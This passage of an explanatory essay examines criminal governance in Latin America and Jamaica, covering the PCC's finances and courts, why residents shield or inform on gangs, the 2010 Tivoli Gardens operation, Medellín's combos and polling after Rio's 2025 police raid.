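Most of the PCC's profit apparently went to members' families. Its largest running cost was the vans and buses that took relatives to visit distant prisons, at about R$85,000 (US$45,500) a month. Phones and couriers cost about R$20,000. The PCC also paid for funerals, and once spent US$500 on Easter eggs for children. If those months were typical and 14% of debts went unpaid, a year's crack sales would have brought in about R$1.2 million after costs, only a little more than a year of this transport cost.

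Other help was for committing crimes. One document proposed regional "aid banks" for members who had just left prison. Each bank would have R$500,000 in cash and a stock of weapons that included 20 automatic rifles and 30 grenades. Borrowers were to ask for weapons in proportion to the job, so that nobody would request a machine gun to rob a car. The leadership approved the plan.

### Why a 15-day suspension hurts

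The PCC punished missed payments with suspension and expulsion, not beatings or killings. The first time a member missed a payment, it suspended him for 15 days, and expelled him if he still did not pay. A second late debt brought a 90-day suspension, with 15 more days to pay, and a third meant automatic expulsion. Dealers who were not members got 20-day suspensions. Of the 203 punishments in the files, only one was violent, an execution. By contrast, the sociologist Michel Misse wrote that Rio's Comando Vermelho killed debtors in public the second time they failed to pay.

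Lessing and Denyer Willis argue that a mild punishment can do serious harm to a criminal if other criminals trust the process behind it. Suppose that 10 dealers in every 100 are cheats. A careful court suspends eight of them and two honest dealers by mistake, so eight out of ten suspended dealers are cheats, and it makes sense to avoid them. A careless court suspends the same eight cheats and 32 honest dealers. Only one in five of its suspended dealers is a cheat, so a suspension is weaker evidence of cheating and does less damage to a dealer's reputation.

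The PCC therefore works hard to avoid mistakes. Serious cases go to trials in which imprisoned leaders hear witnesses, victims and sometimes a kind of defence counsel. Accusers who fail to prove their case may be punished themselves. Bookkeepers are not allowed to record an expulsion until the top leadership has sent a summary of the case. One man accused of killing without permission, an offence that can carry the death penalty, was given time to collect evidence for his defence and used it to run away. Californian prison gangs have no comparable process, and Skarbek says that a prisoner they have decided to kill may not find out until the attack begins.

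The damage lasts because the PCC keeps a file on each member, listing his name, nickname, joining date, sponsor and previous punishments. Members in other states can ask for it. An imprisoned member told Lessing that new arrivals are expected to report their own debts and punishments, and that hiding them causes more trouble than admitting them. Because members can check the files, new arrivals have reason to be honest, and few checks are needed. The files include the case of a man who had pretended to be a member on the street and confessed once he was in prison.

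The sociologist Gabriel Feltran followed one trial on São Paulo's periphery in which the PCC judged a man accused of embezzling from a local drug business. He defended himself bravely, but an earlier 30-day suspension counted against him. The court sentenced him to a beating. A relative said the real punishment was that he could never return to the world of crime.

The files cannot show how much of this depends on reputation and how much on fear. Of 63 people whom the PCC expelled over debts, 27 had left their home towns and could not be found. Lessing and Denyer Willis take this as evidence of stigma, but people also run from creditors who frighten them. An expelled dealer who goes to prison loses the PCC's protection in an overcrowded building that it controls, so a punishment recorded as non-violent can still work through fear of what might happen later. Violent punishments could also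 be recorded in a different set of files, although these files include one execution, which suggests that the bookkeepers did not hide them.

### The ban on killing

From about 2000, the PCC brought its prison rules to São Paulo's poor outskirts. It let many dealers compete but banned killings that its courts had not approved. Some local criminals resisted violently, though many accepted the new rule peacefully. Researchers working there at the time recorded residents saying that killing was "no longer allowed".

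A ban like this can work because many murders lead to others. If a man's friends expect to avenge him, his enemies have a reason to shoot first. A court that both sides fear gives them another way to settle a conflict, and someone who kills without permission has to answer to the whole faction. Residents who are not criminals now also use the courts for everyday disputes, much as residents of Medellín and Maré use gangs.

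São Paulo state's homicide rate fell by about 75% in the years after 2001. The strongest evidence that the PCC contributed is a 2014 study by Ciro Biderman and colleagues, which Lessing and Denyer Willis cite. It compared the change in homicides in neighbourhoods after the PCC arrived with the change over the same period in places it had not reached (a difference-in-differences design). Homicides fell more where the PCC had arrived.

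Skarbek reports that killings in São Paulo's prisons fell substantially after the PCC consolidated its power in 2006. The gang now stops inmates from carrying knives. One prisoner credited the PCC, explaining that "Nobody kills without authorization".

### Other explanations for the fall

State officials have claimed credit for the fall in homicides, and Macaulay writes only that the PCC "allegedly" reduced them. The main alternative explanations are better policing and more imprisonment, stricter gun control, and an ageing population with fewer young men.

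Gun control cannot explain on its own why São Paulo did so much better than Brazil as a whole. Brazil's strict national gun law dates from 2003, after São Paulo's homicides had begun to fall. It also applied to the whole country, which still had 26.5 homicides per 100,000 people in 2013. São Paulo's police may have enforced the law more strictly than others did.

An ageing population should reduce murder, because young men commit most killings and are most of the victims. But if the number of young men fell by a fifth and nothing else changed, killings should also fall by about a fifth, far less than 75%.

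The effect of policing on homicides is harder to separate from the PCC's. São Paulo was locking up many more people in these years, which must have taken some killers off the streets. If Lessing is right, it also gave the PCC more power over everyone who expected to go to prison, which could have made its ban easier to enforce.

Comparing neighbourhoods helps rule out some of these explanations. A national gun law or an ageing population would affect places with and without the PCC in broadly similar ways, so neither should explain a difference between them. Better policing could explain it if policing improved in the same neighbourhoods when the PCC arrived. The PCC may also have found it easier to move into places where a local war was already ending. Even a well-measured local effect does not establish how much of the statewide fall the PCC caused.

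Events outside São Paulo suggest that relations between gangs matter a great deal. The PCC and the Comando Vermelho had been allies since the 1990s, and when their alliance collapsed in 2016, street wars and prison massacres in other states left hundreds dead. In El Salvador, homicides fell after the gangs' 2016 pact. The PCC's ban probably caused a real part of São Paulo's decline, but the evidence doesn't justify crediting it with all of the 75%. The PCC can also end the peace that depends on it, as the 2006 attacks showed.

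### The PCC in 2026

The PCC had about 29,000 baptised members in 2018, according to a count cited by Lessing and Denyer Willis. By then it controlled more than 135 prisons in São Paulo state and had cells in all 27 of Brazil's federal units and at least five neighbouring countries. Many more people deal its drugs or follow its rules without joining.

The PCC's recent growth is clearest in the Amazon. *PCC na Amazônia* (Pirovani, 2026) reports the annual findings of the Fórum Brasileiro de Segurança Pública, a research organisation that studies violence and policing. The Fórum found the PCC in 120 of the region's 773 municipalities in 2026, and in 41 of those it found no rival faction. The number had stayed near 90 for the previous three years (93 in 2023, 89 in 2024 and 90 in 2025). The PCC's presence grew by 33% in 2026, while the Comando Vermelho's grew by 21%.

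The PCC can be present in a town without governing its residents. In the Amazon, it concentrates on moving cocaine from the Andes towards Europe and Africa, so it wants ports, airports, road junctions and the clandestine airstrips at illegal mines. On the Solimões river, it organises pirates who seize rivals' cargo. It often leaves street sales to local gangs and makes commercial agreements with them.

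The Fórum's researchers also see the PCC losing ground in street sales and doing less for prisoners in the north and north-east, where the Comando Vermelho and local groups are gaining. They link this to the leadership's growing interest in exports. Exporting cocaine may well earn more than selling crack on credit in small towns, but the PCC's power over people outside prison came from what it could do for them if they were jailed. A dealer in the north who expects to go to prison now has less reason to pay it.

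## How residents shield criminal groups from the police

A prison gang has little power over neighbours who never expect to go to jail. Yet those neighbours often know where the gang keeps its drugs and where its leader sleeps, and the police usually need someone to tell them. Drawing on more than 300 interviews in Rio, Belo Horizonte, Kingston and Medellín, Arias (2019) argues in *Social Responses to Criminal Governance* that gangs depend on residents to protect them from the state and from other criminals.

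### From silence to the ballot box

Residents mostly shield criminal groups by doing nothing. A resident who sees a drug sale does not phone the police, and they never learn that she saw it. Refusing to testify takes more resolve, because the police already know that the witness knows something. Warning a gang about a patrol is active help, which combo leaders in Medellín said their neighbours gave them. A resident who hides a wanted man can be prosecuted. Barricades and marches need many people to act together in public. Electing the group's candidate may help it most, since an ally in office can protect it for years.

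The kinds of help that benefit a group most are not always the ones residents give most freely. In Rocinha, a large favela in Rio, the gang leader backed a candidate for the city council in 2008 and closed the area to rival campaigns. His candidate won. Arias reports that two years later the gang leader fabricated evidence that led to the arrest of a local critic who had run against his choice for the state legislature.

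The Comando Vermelho was more violent in Santa Quitéria, a municipality of 40,000 people in Ceará, where it backed the mayor's re-election in 2024. According to *Facções eleitorais* (Abreu, 2026), a businessman who rented sound trucks to the rival campaign was found dead three days before the vote. The group also drove a hundred of the rival's campaign workers out of town with only the clothes they were wearing. Because the ballot is secret, frightened residents could still have voted for the rival, but few people left in town dared to ask them to.

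Protests are just as hard to interpret. In 2001, after police killed a young man uninvolved in crime and dragged his body through the Cantagalo favela in Rio, residents protested and set a car on fire in a nearby middle-class neighbourhood. With an election approaching, the state government changed how it policed the area, and relations between residents and police improved for a time. Arias notes that gangs usually support such protests, but these residents were angry about the killing. In Rocinha in 2004, outsiders advertised a protest concert as a stand against a gang war. Residents described it as a protest against the police too, which was safer for local leaders, who would have to live with whichever gang won.

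### Five reasons for the same silence

Suppose a woman sees a young man carry a rifle into the house next door and tells nobody. She could have any of five motives:

- **Fear of reprisal.** The gang may beat, expel or kill her if it finds out.
- **Gratitude.** The gang once paid for her mother's medicine.
- **Dependence.** She relies on the gang to keep thieves away, or her son earns his wages from it.
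- **Kinship.** The young man is her nephew.
- **Distrust of the police.** She expects officers to ignore her, tell the gang who called, or come in shooting.

These cases all look the same to the police because nobody calls them, but some motives would last longer than others. If the gang stopped helping people, a dependent resident would soon have no reason to protect it, while a grateful one might go on protecting it for years. Fear should fade once the gang can no longer hurt anyone. Distrust of the police has little to do with loyalty to the gang, since a resident who would never call them might still be delighted if the gang disappeared.

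Residents usually have several of these motives at once. Arias describes gang members as part of local networks of family and friends, and as a source of income for some households. Police violence adds to residents' distrust of the police. Montini and Trudeau (2026) report in *Under the Radar* that police in Rio killed more than 1,800 people in 2019. They also interviewed a favela resident in São Paulo who had watched officers violently evict her neighbours. She asked whether she was expected to go "to the same guys" to report that her husband had slapped her.

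### When a resident would inform

Armies fighting insurgents face a similar problem, because they can rarely find rebels without help from the people around them. *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?* (2011), by Eli Berman, Jacob Shapiro and Joseph Felter, treats the war in Iraq as a contest over information, in which civilians decide whether to tell the government what they know and both sides try to influence them with services and violence.

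The same idea gives a simple rule for one resident of a gang-run neighbourhood. She informs if

p(B − S) > rC

Here p is the chance that her tip removes the group, and B is what she gains if the group is removed. S is the value of the services she would lose, r is the chance that the group finds out who informed, and C is the harm it would then do to her.

With the illustrative values p = 0.1, B = 100, S = 20, r = 0.05 and C = 200, the expected gain is 0.1 × 80 = 8 and the expected loss is 0.05 × 200 = 10, so she stays silent. The table changes one thing at a time, except in the last row, where her tip is also completely anonymous.

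| Change | Expected gain, p(B − S) | Expected cost, rC | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8 | 10 | Silence |
| Chance of discovery falls to 1% | 8 | 2 | She informs |
| Chance that the tip works rises to 15% | 12 | 10 | She informs |
| Services are worth 120, and nobody can identify her | −2 | 0 | Silence |

With the other starting numbers unchanged, she informs if the chance of discovery falls below 4%. She also informs if better policing raises a tip's chance of working above 12.5%. But if the gang's services are worth more to her than its removal, she won't inform even if there is no chance of discovery, because she does not want the tip to succeed.

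This can be tested by giving residents a safe way to inform. If tips arrive, fear was the reason for their silence. If none arrive, gratitude is not necessarily the reason, because a tip may bring a police raid that hurts the neighbourhood whether or not it removes the gang. If there is a 30% chance of a raid that would do the resident 30 units of harm, the expected harm is 9. This exceeds the expected gain of 8, so she stays silent even with perfect anonymity and no fondness for the gang. She may also expect a worse gang to take over, which would make B small or even negative.

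### Rio's anonymous hotline

Disque Denúncia, an independent organisation in Rio, has taken anonymous tips by telephone and passed them to the police since 1995. Magaloni, Franco-Vivanco and Melo report in *Killing in the Slums* that it has taken more than two million calls and does not record or trace them. It advertises its number on supermarket bags and public transport.

Many callers inform on gangs. Montini and Trudeau found that drug trafficking and illegal guns were the two most common topics. Magaloni and colleagues analysed the text of about 212,000 calls from 2002 to 2016, and some contained information that a gang would want to hide. After a war over Rocinha in 2004, callers reported the location of a drug boss who had supposedly fled. When the state moved into Complexo do Alemão, the Comando Vermelho's stronghold, in November 2010, callers reported where its traffickers had gone,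 and some described groups of more than 100 heavily armed men arriving in other favelas.

These people were willing to inform when they did not have to give their names. By the anonymity test, fear explains at least part of residents' silence when police knock on their doors. We cannot tell from the calls how large that part is, because we do not know how many residents saw the same things and did not call.

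The data have other weaknesses:

- Nobody knows who the callers are. A rival gang can phone in a tip, and one angry neighbour can call twenty times.
- Callers also complain about noise and poor public services, so the total number of calls is a bad measure of informing on gangs.
- Anonymity on the telephone may not be enough. If only three families can see into a yard, the gang may guess who called.
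- Some callers reported that police officers took bribes or warned traffickers about operations. People who believe this have less reason to expect a tip to work, and more reason to fear that its details will reach the gang.

A fall in calls is therefore ambiguous. In 2007 a militia drove the drug traffickers out of Batan, a favela in the west of Rio, and reports about the militia's activities then dropped sharply. Residents may have had less to complain about. But in 2008 the militia kidnapped and tortured a team of journalists who were investigating it, so residents may also have been afraid to report it.

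Montini and Trudeau provide better evidence about distrust of the police, using reports of violence against women from 2008 to 2022. They compared each police precinct with itself over time and accounted for statewide changes. In months when police killed more people than usual, the hotline received more reports. A typical increase in killings went with a 35% rise over the average number of calls, while reports made directly to the police did not change significantly. Homicides by other people also predicted more calls, so some of the extra calls may reflect more violence against women. However, the shift towards the hotline remained after accounting for these homicides.

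In May 2016, the hotline ran short of money and stopped answering calls between 11 pm and 6 am, without publicising the change. Calls about violence against women fell by 45% over the next 30 days, or about 197 reports, while the police received at most about 95 extra reports at night. More than half of the missing reports therefore seem to have reached neither the hotline nor the police. The fall was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used a window of 10 to 13 days, which makes the estimate less certain.

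Calls about drugs and weapons barely changed when the night service stopped. The hotline was still anonymous during the day, and someone who has noticed a drug house can wait until morning to call, whereas a woman whose husband is beating her needs help at once. The finding therefore doesn't show that anonymity matters less to people who inform on gangs.

### Tivoli Gardens, 2010

Residents of Tivoli Gardens, in west Kingston, shielded a gang leader in many ways. The neighbourhood replaced a squatter settlement called Back-O-Wall in the 1960s. Jamaica's two main parties were then giving housing and other state benefits to loyal supporters and using violence to hold their areas, which Jamaicans call garrisons. According to a 1997 national report quoted in Yonique Campbell's *Commissions of Enquiry and the Potential for Policy Change* (2016), gang leaders in these places tried and punished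 offenders without the state. Leaders close to the local member of parliament also got preferential access to contracts and jobs.

Tivoli Gardens supported the Jamaica Labour Party. Its don, Christopher "Dudus" Coke, had dominated the area for nearly 15 years, and his father had been a gang leader before him. Its member of parliament, Bruce Golding, was also the prime minister.

In August 2009, the United States indicted Coke for trafficking drugs and guns and asked Jamaica to hand him over. Golding refused for nine months. In mid-May 2010, after calls for his resignation, he announced that the extradition would go ahead.

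On 20 May, hundreds of people, or thousands by some accounts, marched through downtown Kingston in support of Coke. Most were women and children dressed in white. Some said they were willing to die for him, and one told a reporter that Coke fed all of them. Police had said gunmen were holding residents hostage and seizing their phones, which the marchers angrily denied. The march ended near parliament, when police blocked the road and one officer fired a shot.

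Coke helped organise the march. A protester told The Gleaner (*Diehards defend 'Dudus'*, 2010) that Coke had instructed them to wear white instead of the party's green, to show that the march was not political. Local marshals kept the crowd in order, and a reporter for Nation News (2010) thought the event looked highly organised. Frightened marchers would have denied being hostages as loudly as devoted ones, so the denials are weak evidence of loyalty.

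Coke's supporters blocked the streets, stockpiled petrol and wove high-voltage cables into the barricades. The Gleaner (2015) reported that Owen Ellington, the former police commissioner, later testified about booby traps, sandbagged firing positions and gunmen with night-vision goggles. Ellington had commanded the operation, so he had reason to stress the danger. But gunmen also attacked police stations, and Amnesty International's *Jamaica* (2011) records that more than half of the at least 54 people injured in the police operations were members of the security forces.

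The government declared a state of emergency on 23 May, and police and soldiers entered Tivoli Gardens the next day. The army fired 37 mortar rounds into three open spaces, and officers said this would keep women and children indoors. A resident who called herself Marsha told Inter Press Service's *Jamaica* (2010) that nearly 100 people sheltered with her in a neighbour's two-room flat. She said she saw police take two brothers and another boy out of their homes and shoot them.

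The Public Defender, an official who investigates complaints against the state, counted 74 dead civilians and one dead soldier. Residents put civilian deaths closer to 200, according to the Penn Museum's *Tivoli Stories*. Coke had escaped, but the police later arrested him and he went to prison in the United States. The Jamaica Star's *'Dudus' to spend another year behind bars* (2026) reported in October that he was still in prison.

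A three-member commission of enquiry heard evidence for more than 90 days and published its report in June 2016. *Never again* (Barrett, 2016) reported that the commission listed 15 people whom police might have murdered. The commissioners believed Marjorie Williams, who testified that masked policemen took her two sons from their home and executed them. They called the mortar fire "reckless and wholly disproportionate" because the rounds landed less than 550 metres from homes, when international guidelines required 700. They also thought the false times given by two police commanders could have helped officers distance themselves from the killings.

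The commission called for a parliamentary apology, an end to government and party resources for dons, and a ban on several officers leading future operations. Global Voices (2017) reported that a police review rejected the recommendation about the officers in 2017.

Nearly all the residents who testified said they had never seen gunmen in Tivoli Gardens and did not know who had built the barricades. This is hard to believe, since they had to walk past the barricades. Coke had been in an American prison for years by then, so fear of him personally does not explain this well. Some residents may have stayed loyal, or feared the men who remained. Others had lost relatives, and admitting that there were gunmen in the neighbourhood would have helped the police justify the killings.

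*Tivoli Enquiry* (Henry, 2015) reports testimony from Delroy Hewitt, a retired police commander, which suggests that residents protected the gang out of fear. Hewitt said that Coke had people killed for breaking his rules and that others were beaten or cut with chainsaws. He said that young women had a duty to go to the front line with their babies when police arrived, and that a remnant of the gang was still enforcing silence. He thought most residents were law-abiding people trapped in the system. His own force was under investigation, but this view of the residents did not obviously excuse it, since it made the people who died more likely to be innocent.

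Marsha's praise for Coke is harder to attribute to fear of him than the slogans at the march. Three weeks after the assault, when Coke had fled and left his supporters to face the army, she still called him a good man. She gave a false name and whispered because she was afraid that soldiers or police would hear her. She was only one woman whom a journalist chose to interview, so her view cannot be taken as the neighbourhood's.

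Before May 2010, a resident who wanted Coke gone still had little reason to inform on him. The prime minister represented her district and was blocking his extradition, so a tip had almost no chance of working. The assault would have given her another reason not to call the police.

### When residents turn on a group

In 2014, residents of Tivoli Gardens and neighbouring Denham Town marched again, this time against gang violence. Coke's arrest had split the local gangs into factions that were fighting each other, and the marches did not end the fighting. Arias argues that public protest against gangs is rare and usually happens when they are weak and at war. A single strong gang can punish protesters and is unlikely to change its behaviour for them. Weak gangs are less able to retaliate, and residents have less to lose by protesting because these gangs stop providing services.

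People who face a strong gang tend to resist it more quietly. In Medellín, former paramilitaries threatened community leaders to gain control of budgets that the city let neighbourhoods allocate. In one district, civic leaders used their seats on the local council to disqualify groups with paramilitary ties, and they worked with outside organisations to get the state to check contracts. This helped the government identify criminal front companies. Elsewhere in the city, criminals murdered or expelled leaders who resisted.

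The best-known revolt took place in the Mexican state of Michoacán. The Knights Templar, a cartel that presented itself as the people's protector, was taking fees from lime growers, ranchers and shopkeepers, and residents also accused its members of rape. In February 2013, residents of Tepalcatepec and La Ruana took up arms and expelled the cartel. Other towns followed, and within a year the self-defence forces, or *autodefensas*, held much of the Tierra Caliente region.

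In the informing rule, the cartel's abuses had raised B, and it had little S left to offer. Residents still did not rely on tips, because they believed that the local police worked for the Templars. A tip would probably have reached the cartel and was unlikely to remove it. The residents' earlier silence had therefore hidden a great deal of hatred, and outsiders could easily have mistaken that silence for support.

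Federal forces moved in from January 2014, and that May the government brought many of the armed residents into an official Rural Force. By early 2015, the Templars' main leaders were dead or in prison. But former Templars had joined some of the self-defence groups, and Los Viagras, who fought in the movement, became a criminal group. Hipólito Mora, the lime grower who had led the uprising in La Ruana, kept denouncing the criminals who replaced the Templars. Gunmen killed him there in June 2023.

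## How much loyalty criminal rule buys

Residents of Michoacán put up with the Knights Templar in silence before they took up arms against them. Combo leaders in Medellín judge their neighbours by similar outward signs, and some conclude that the neighbours love them. Asking residents in private is a better way to learn how they feel, although people can be afraid of interviewers too.

### What Medellín's residents think of the combos

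In their 2019 survey, Blattman and colleagues asked residents how much they trusted the local combo, how fair they thought it was and how satisfied they were with it. They also asked whether their neighbours trusted the combo and were satisfied with it, then asked the same five questions about the state. Averaging the answers gives a legitimacy score from 0 to 1, where 0.33 means "a little" and 0.66 means "somewhat".

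Combos scored 0.43 on average and the state 0.58. The combos' score doesn't suggest devotion, but it is high for groups that sell cocaine and threaten people. The gap was widest on personal trust (0.36 for the combo, 0.57 for the state) and less than half as wide on satisfaction (0.51 and 0.60). Some people seem satisfied with how the combo deals with thieves even though they don't trust its members.

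Residents also estimated their neighbours' trust in the combo to be at least 0.47, while their own averaged 0.36. There was almost no such gap for the state. People may be embarrassed to admit that they trust criminals, in which case real trust is higher than 0.36. Or they may overestimate their neighbours' support for the combo. That would protect the combo, because residents who think their whole street is loyal will expect somebody to report them if they inform.

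Only 46% of respondents agreed that the neighbourhood would be better off without the combo. Some of the others feared what might follow if it disappeared, and some were satisfied with the work of the *muchachos*, or "local boys". Trusting the combo does not seem to mean rejecting the state, since neighbourhoods' scores for the two are almost uncorrelated (−0.08).

Combos have more legitimacy in neighbourhoods where they step in more often. The correlation is 0.55, so differences in combo governance predict about 30% of the variation in legitimacy. This fits the belief of some leaders that governing wins people over, but the correlation could have other causes. Combos may govern most where residents already accept them, because a friendly neighbourhood is easier to run. A combo that fought off guerrilla-linked militias in the 1980s may have earned respect then and kept it. The same residents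 answered both sets of questions, and someone who likes the combo may remember more of the times it helped. Fear could also produce the correlation, if powerful combos step in often and make residents careful about what they say about them.

The ideal experiment would be to make randomly chosen combos govern more and see whether residents became more loyal. Nobody can do that, but a 1987 decision by Medellín's council allowed the team to try something similar.

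### The new borders of 1987

In 1987, Medellín's council divided the city's six districts into 16, called *comunas*, which created 13 new borders inside the old districts. Police stations and the city's offices for disputes and family problems serve only their own comuna, but anyone can cross a border to use a school or clinic.

Suppose two neighbouring blocks both relied on offices 1,000 metres away, until a new border put one of them in a comuna whose offices were 1,400 metres away. Over the next three decades, the city hired many more police and spent far more on security, and the other block was 400 metres closer to that growth.

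Police stations may attract shops, and combos may also like to govern near shops, so comparing blocks near a station with blocks far from one could mix up the effect of the state with the effect of commerce. Comparing two blocks on either side of a new border avoids this problem because both have the same shops within reach.

Blattman and colleagues matched each surveyed block near a new border with the closest surveyed block on the other side. Both had to be within 300 metres of the border, and the team left out borders that followed rivers or ridges. This gave about 570 pairs. The median difference in distance to the state was about 400 metres, but in a tenth of pairs it was under 40 metres and in another tenth it was over 1,100. The team then estimated

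ΔY = a + bΔd + cΔX + gB + e

ΔY is the difference between the two blocks in some outcome, such as combo legitimacy, and Δd is how much closer one block is to the state, in hundreds of metres. ΔX stands for other differences between the blocks, B for their distances to a fixed point on the border, and e for chance. The constant a varies from border to border. The aim is to estimate b, the effect of being 100 metres closer to the state.

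The table shows the results for a block 400 metres closer to the state. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if distance had no effect.

| Outcome | Average score near the borders | Change | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State governance | 0.41 | +11% | 0.19 |
| State accessibility | 0.42 | +12% | 0.05 |
| Combo governance | 0.32 | +24% | 0.03 |
| Combo accessibility | 0.54 | +18% | 0.02 |
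| State legitimacy | 0.58 | +1% | 0.88 |
| Combo legitimacy | 0.42 | +5% | 0.75 |

Combos governed more where the state was closer, mainly near profitable drug markets, as the team's model predicts. But residents did not trust them noticeably more as a result.

### How far to trust the border study

The method works only if the blocks in each pair were alike in everything except their distance to the state. The team checked 17 characteristics, including residents' age and education, the slope of the land and the distance to shops. Fifteen showed no significant relation to the change in distance. The exceptions were that blocks closer to the state were slightly newer and their distance to the nearest school differed by about 54 metres. With 17 tests, one or two such differences are likely by chance. The population figures come from the 1993 census, six years after the change, because no earlier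 figures were available.

As another check, the team paired blocks within the same comuna as if a border separated them, and repeated this 1,500 times. The effect on combo governance at the real borders was at the edge of the range that these false borders produced, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of any block-level record of gangs before 1987. If the council drew the new borders around gang territories, the two sides of a border might already have differed. This is less of a worry because most combo territories cross the borders today, but the territories could have moved in 30 years.

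The study is weaker evidence about loyalty than about governance. The estimated rise in combo legitimacy at 400 metres is about 0.02, but the margin of error runs from a fall of roughly 0.09 to a rise of 0.13. Combo governance rose by about 0.08, so even if legitimacy had risen just as much, the study could have missed it.

Two features of the design would also tend to hide an effect. The same combo often controls both blocks, so residents on each side may be judging the same gang by its reputation. And the border affected combo governance only indirectly, by changing how close people were to the state, and a stronger state nearby could alter people's view of the combo in other ways. For instance, residents closer to the state were considerably more likely to call the combo's fee too high, which could cancel out gratitude for its services.

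### Trust near the drug corners

The average hides a difference between neighbourhoods. A crime journalist and a former leader of one of the larger criminal organisations mapped the city's 139 main drug markets for the team. Most of these markets appeared after 1987, and combos that govern well may have attracted them. The team therefore used older information, above all how close a block was to richer neighbourhoods, to predict where the markets would be. It then let the effect of distance vary with the prediction:

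effect of being 100 metres closer = b + kz

Here z is how close an area is to the predicted markets, in standard deviations (the usual unit for how far something is from average). For combo legitimacy, b is 0.004 and k is −0.011. The next table shows the estimates multiplied by four, which gives the effect of being 400 metres closer to the state.

| Neighbourhood | Combo governance | Combo legitimacy | State legitimacy |
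| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One standard deviation farther from drug markets | +0.03 | +0.06 | +0.05 |
| Average | +0.07 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| One standard deviation closer to drug markets | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.03 |

Combos lost legitimacy in the neighbourhoods where they increased their governing most. Blattman and colleagues put the fall at about 10%, but that figure is the gap between the change in these neighbourhoods and the change in an average one. Legitimacy rose slightly in the average neighbourhood, so the net fall is closer to 7%. The statistical evidence is stronger for the gap than for the net fall, which is small compared with its margin of error.

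The researchers offer two explanations. Combo leaders may overestimate how much loyalty governing brings them. A leader mostly hears from people who want something from him or are afraid of him, so this would be an easy mistake to make. Alternatively, governing may earn goodwill, but residents' resentment of the drug trade may outweigh it, and the combo would be even less popular if it did not keep order. Residents told the team that drug corners brought strangers into the neighbourhood, created local addicts and caused disorder.

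Choosing between these explanations would require a comparison with neighbourhoods where a combo sells just as many drugs but keeps no order. The border study does not provide one. If the combo's legitimacy were much lower there, governing would be limiting the damage from drug selling. Under either explanation, governing can still benefit a combo by keeping the police away.

State legitimacy also fell near drug markets. Residents may blame the police for tolerating drug corners that everyone can see, or more police near those corners may lead to more searches and bribes. Either would make residents less willing to help the police without making them fonder of the combo.

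### Polls after the Rio raid

Opinion about police raids seems like another way to measure loyalty, since people who side with a gang should oppose attacks on it. On 28 October 2025, police raided the Alemão and Penha favela complexes in Rio, and more than 120 people died. Within days, newspapers and social media reported that 87% of the city's favela residents approved of the raid.

The figure came from the polling company AtlasIntel. RioOnWatch, a news site that also works with favela communities, called the polls misleading. It reports that AtlasIntel surveyed 1,527 adults in the city on 29 and 30 October, recruiting them through banner advertisements on websites. Overall, 62.2% approved of the raid. The published results did not give the number of respondents who lived in favelas, and the news portal UOL mentioned the total sample only on the last of 16 slides.

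RioOnWatch may be too harsh in suspecting that very few favela residents took part. The city's 1.4 million favela residents are a little over a fifth of its population, so a proportional sample would have included about 340 of them. If AtlasIntel had picked them at random, the margin of error would have been only about four points.

The more serious problem is who answers. Many favela residents have unreliable internet access or use it mainly through phone apps, where they are less likely to see a survey banner. Those who do see one may not want to give an opinion about the police on a website that could record their location. AtlasIntel adjusts its samples to match the population, and industry observers ranked it the most accurate pollster of the 2020 US presidential election, but adjusting for age or income cannot correct for residents who are too afraid to respond. Favelas also differ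 from one another, since militias control some of them and residents there seldom experience raids.

Three other companies polled the wider public in the same days, and all found majority support. Datafolha telephoned 626 people in the metropolitan region, and 57% agreed that the raid was a success. Paraná Pesquisas (2025) polled 800 people in the city and found 69.6% support, and Quaest polled 1,500 people across the state and found 64% approval. None of the four companies has disclosed who paid for its poll, because Brazil requires this only for election polls.

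AtlasIntel found 55% approval nationally, according to The Brazilian Report. Ipsos-Ipec's *Para 40% dos brasileiros o alto número de mortes em uma operação* (2025) found 69% in a poll from 6 to 10 November. Most people in these polls do not live where police carry out raids.

### Asking the people who live with raids

Redes da Maré, a community organisation in the Maré favelas, and five partner groups ran a much larger survey between 13 and 31 January 2026. Forty local residents interviewed 4,080 adults face to face, 1,020 each in Alemão, Penha, Maré and Rocinha. The results are weighted by each area's adult population, so Maré counts for 44% of the total.

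Interviewers filled quotas for gender, age and part of the neighbourhood. They could not interview anyone they knew, more than one person in a household, or anyone whom another respondent had suggested. Since they did not choose people at random, nobody can calculate a true margin of error, but the organisers suggest about two points as a rough guide.

Most respondents (73%) disagreed with the police operations in their own area, while 25% agreed. When asked whether large operations like the one in October should happen in more favelas, 85% said no, 7% said sometimes and 7% said yes. Even among respondents who supported raids in general, 63% said no.

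This is far from 87% approval, but the surveys are not directly comparable. AtlasIntel asked about one raid during the first two days, while Redes da Maré asked mainly about raids in general more than ten weeks later. Its question about repeating the October raid also mentioned that 117 suspects had died. AtlasIntel's figure covers favelas across the city, while Redes da Maré chose four areas with many raids. Redes da Maré also campaigns for a different security policy, and its report ends by calling for one, so its choice of questions deserves some caution.

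The 25% figure is probably too low, because some supporters of raids may have been afraid to say so to a local interviewer. But for true support to be 50%, half of all supporters would have had to hide their view, and for it to be 87%, about seven in ten would have had to. Concealment on that scale is hard to believe, so 25% is probably closer to the truth than 87% for these four areas.

Opposing a police raid is weak evidence of loyalty to a gang. Of those who disagreed with raids, 67% wanted police to conduct them differently and only 31% wanted no raids in favelas. About 41% of the opponents felt some anger at the drug traffickers.

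Opponents of the raids also had other reasons to object. Among those who had experienced an operation themselves or through a relative, 51% said it had stopped someone in the family from moving around. More than a third reported that police had entered or damaged property, and about a quarter reported assault or humiliation. Across the whole sample, 43% thought that raids made their families less safe, 52% saw no difference and 4% saw an improvement. Someone who expects a raid to achieve nothing and perhaps damage her home can oppose it without caring what happens to the gang.

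About 78% of respondents feared the police at least a little during operations, while 40% feared the traffickers. Redes da Maré warns that the figure for traffickers may be too low because people did not feel free to answer, or because they are used to having armed men around every day. Even supporters of raids were more likely to fear the police (59%) than the traffickers (53%).

### How fear changes the answers

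Fear can push answers in either direction. A person who thinks an interviewer might talk to the gang will exaggerate her trust in it and hide her support for raids. If she suspects the interviewer works for the police, she may do the opposite. Others refuse to answer or say they don't know.

In group discussions before Redes da Maré's survey of residents, one participant said that "fear also answers surveys." In the survey, 52% of respondents were afraid, at least sometimes, to tell friends and neighbours their opinions about public security, and the share was the same among supporters and opponents of raids.

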